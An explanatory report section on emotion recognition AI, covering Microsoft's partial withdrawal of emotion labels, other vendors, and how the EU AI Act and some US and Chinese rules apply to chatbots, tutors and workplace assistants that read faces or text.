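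The withdrawal had limits. Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’* reported that Microsoft said the features could still be valuable in "controlled accessibility scenarios". Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the company's wording concerned "open-ended API access", meaning general sale to developers, and so did not rule out every use. Microsoft also continued to sell software that identifies people, but began requiring customers to apply for it. According to IT Business Edge, features that find a face or measure its angle and blur remained open to everyone.

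Most other vendors have kept selling emotion labels. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Amazon and Meta had scaled back their use of facial recognition, but Amazon's Rekognition still returns emotion labels. SiliconANGLE also reported that Zoom was considering "emotion AI" features and that the privacy group Fight for the Future had campaigned against them. The AI Incident Database's *Emotion Detection Models Showed Disparate Performance along Racial Lines* names both Microsoft and Megvii, the company behind Face++, based on Rhue's audit. Face++ remains in the market that Microsoft has since left. Developers who lost access to Microsoft's labels could also have switched to another vendor or, more recently, to a multimodal model, so Microsoft's decision may have reduced its own contribution to the problem more than it reduced the problem overall.

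### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed rules on emotion recognition software. It defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data from faces and voices. Its emotion recognition rules don't cover a chatbot that judges a user's mood only from the meaning of typed words, because that isn't biometric data.

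Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies regardless of accuracy or consent, so it covers even a classifier that is equally accurate for every demographic group.

Emotion recognition that the EU AI Act doesn't ban is high-risk, as the European Commission (2026) confirms in its guidelines on transparency. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Providers must also look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights. However, the Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, and a regulator might not consider 95 extra apologies per 1,000 turns serious enough to count.

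These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition, partly because the official standards were late. A high-risk system in use before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the bans apply regardless. So a bank that launched its chatbot in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could avoid the high-risk duties, while a bank that launched an identical one a month later could not. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

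The duty to tell people has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The company that uses the system must inform everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. One of the Commission's examples is a pop-up before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The Act doesn't require the notice to include the reasons for reading people's emotions or the system's error rates. The Commission also stresses that a notice does not make an unlawful use lawful.

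The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of emotion recognition. One is a call-centre system that infers anger from a customer's voice to decide when to bring in a human agent, which is very similar to what the bank's chatbot does with a face. Other examples are software that measures players' frustration and a watch that detects boredom. The guidelines exclude a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep, because fatigue is a physical state, and one that only counts how often a news presenter smiles.

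The smile exception probably doesn't cover a chatbot that soothes a user in response to a lowered brow. Such a chatbot treats the brow as a sign of a feeling, even if its label is changed from "angry" to "brow lowered." These guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, and courts have the final word on what the Act means.

The 2026 amendment makes it easier to test for bias. European data protection law gives special protection to information such as racial or ethnic origin, which can stop a company from collecting the data it needs to measure bias. The European Union now lets both the makers and the users of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A company that only uses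 the system is allowed, but not required, to process data for this purpose.

This permission suits a one-off test better than a chatbot that has to know every user's ethnicity to choose a face model. Guessing ethnicity from the face is even riskier legally. The Act bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, and categorising people by ethnic origin is high-risk even where it is legal, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains. A company might argue that its guess is technically necessary within another service and therefore exempt under the Act's definition of biometric categorisation. Age-adjusted models are easier to use legally because estimating age or sex from a face is less restricted, though companies generally have to tell users.

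### Rules elsewhere and duties to detect distress

Few laws outside the EU deal with emotion labels directly. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. This requirement may cover software that maps key points on a face. But the act exempts financial institutions subject to a federal privacy law, so it probably wouldn't protect the bank's customer.

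Some newer laws require chatbots to respond to distress. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for such conversations, including a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Both laws exclude chatbots that companies use only for customer service. Both apply to what users express to the chatbot, so an operator can comply by analysing messages, without a camera.

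In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a broader duty in draft rules that would have required providers of human-like chatbots to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. Providers could try to do this from text, but such a rule gives them a reason to add a camera. If emotion labels based on camera images were as inaccurate as those in the earlier calculation, nearly all alerts about acute distress would be false.

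### A consumer chatbot, a tutor and a workplace assistant

Under EU law, the same software can be legal in a bank and illegal in a school. The table covers cases where no medical or safety exception applies.

| Source of the emotion estimate | Bank's customer chatbot | School's tutor | Workplace assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| face | legal with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | banned | banned |
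| meaning of typed words | outside the emotion recognition rules | outside the emotion recognition rules | outside the emotion recognition rules |

A bank may use a chatbot that reads customers' faces if it tells them by the time the reading starts and complies with data protection law. It should also tell them that they are talking to AI, since the European Commission's guidelines list helpdesk chatbots among the systems that must disclose this. For now, the AI Act doesn't require the bank to test whether the chatbot works equally well for older and younger customers. If the chatbot passes a conversation to an employee on video, the software must not read the employee's face, because that would be emotion recognition at work.

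A tutor that works like Aura would be illegal in an EU school, because helping someone understand inflation is neither a medical nor a safety purpose. The ban refers to educational institutions, so it probably doesn't cover an adult who uses the same tutor at home, but it would probably apply if a university required its students to use the tutor. The tutor could still ask learners whether an explanation helped, or use their answers to exercises to decide when to simplify.

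The ban also covers an office assistant that analyzes employees' faces and offers encouragement when they look stressed, even if they like it and their manager never sees the emotion labels. The employer could avoid the ban by having the assistant infer frustration from what employees type, but if the text classifier made the errors that Dorn and colleagues found, it would too often label messages in African American Vernacular English as angry.
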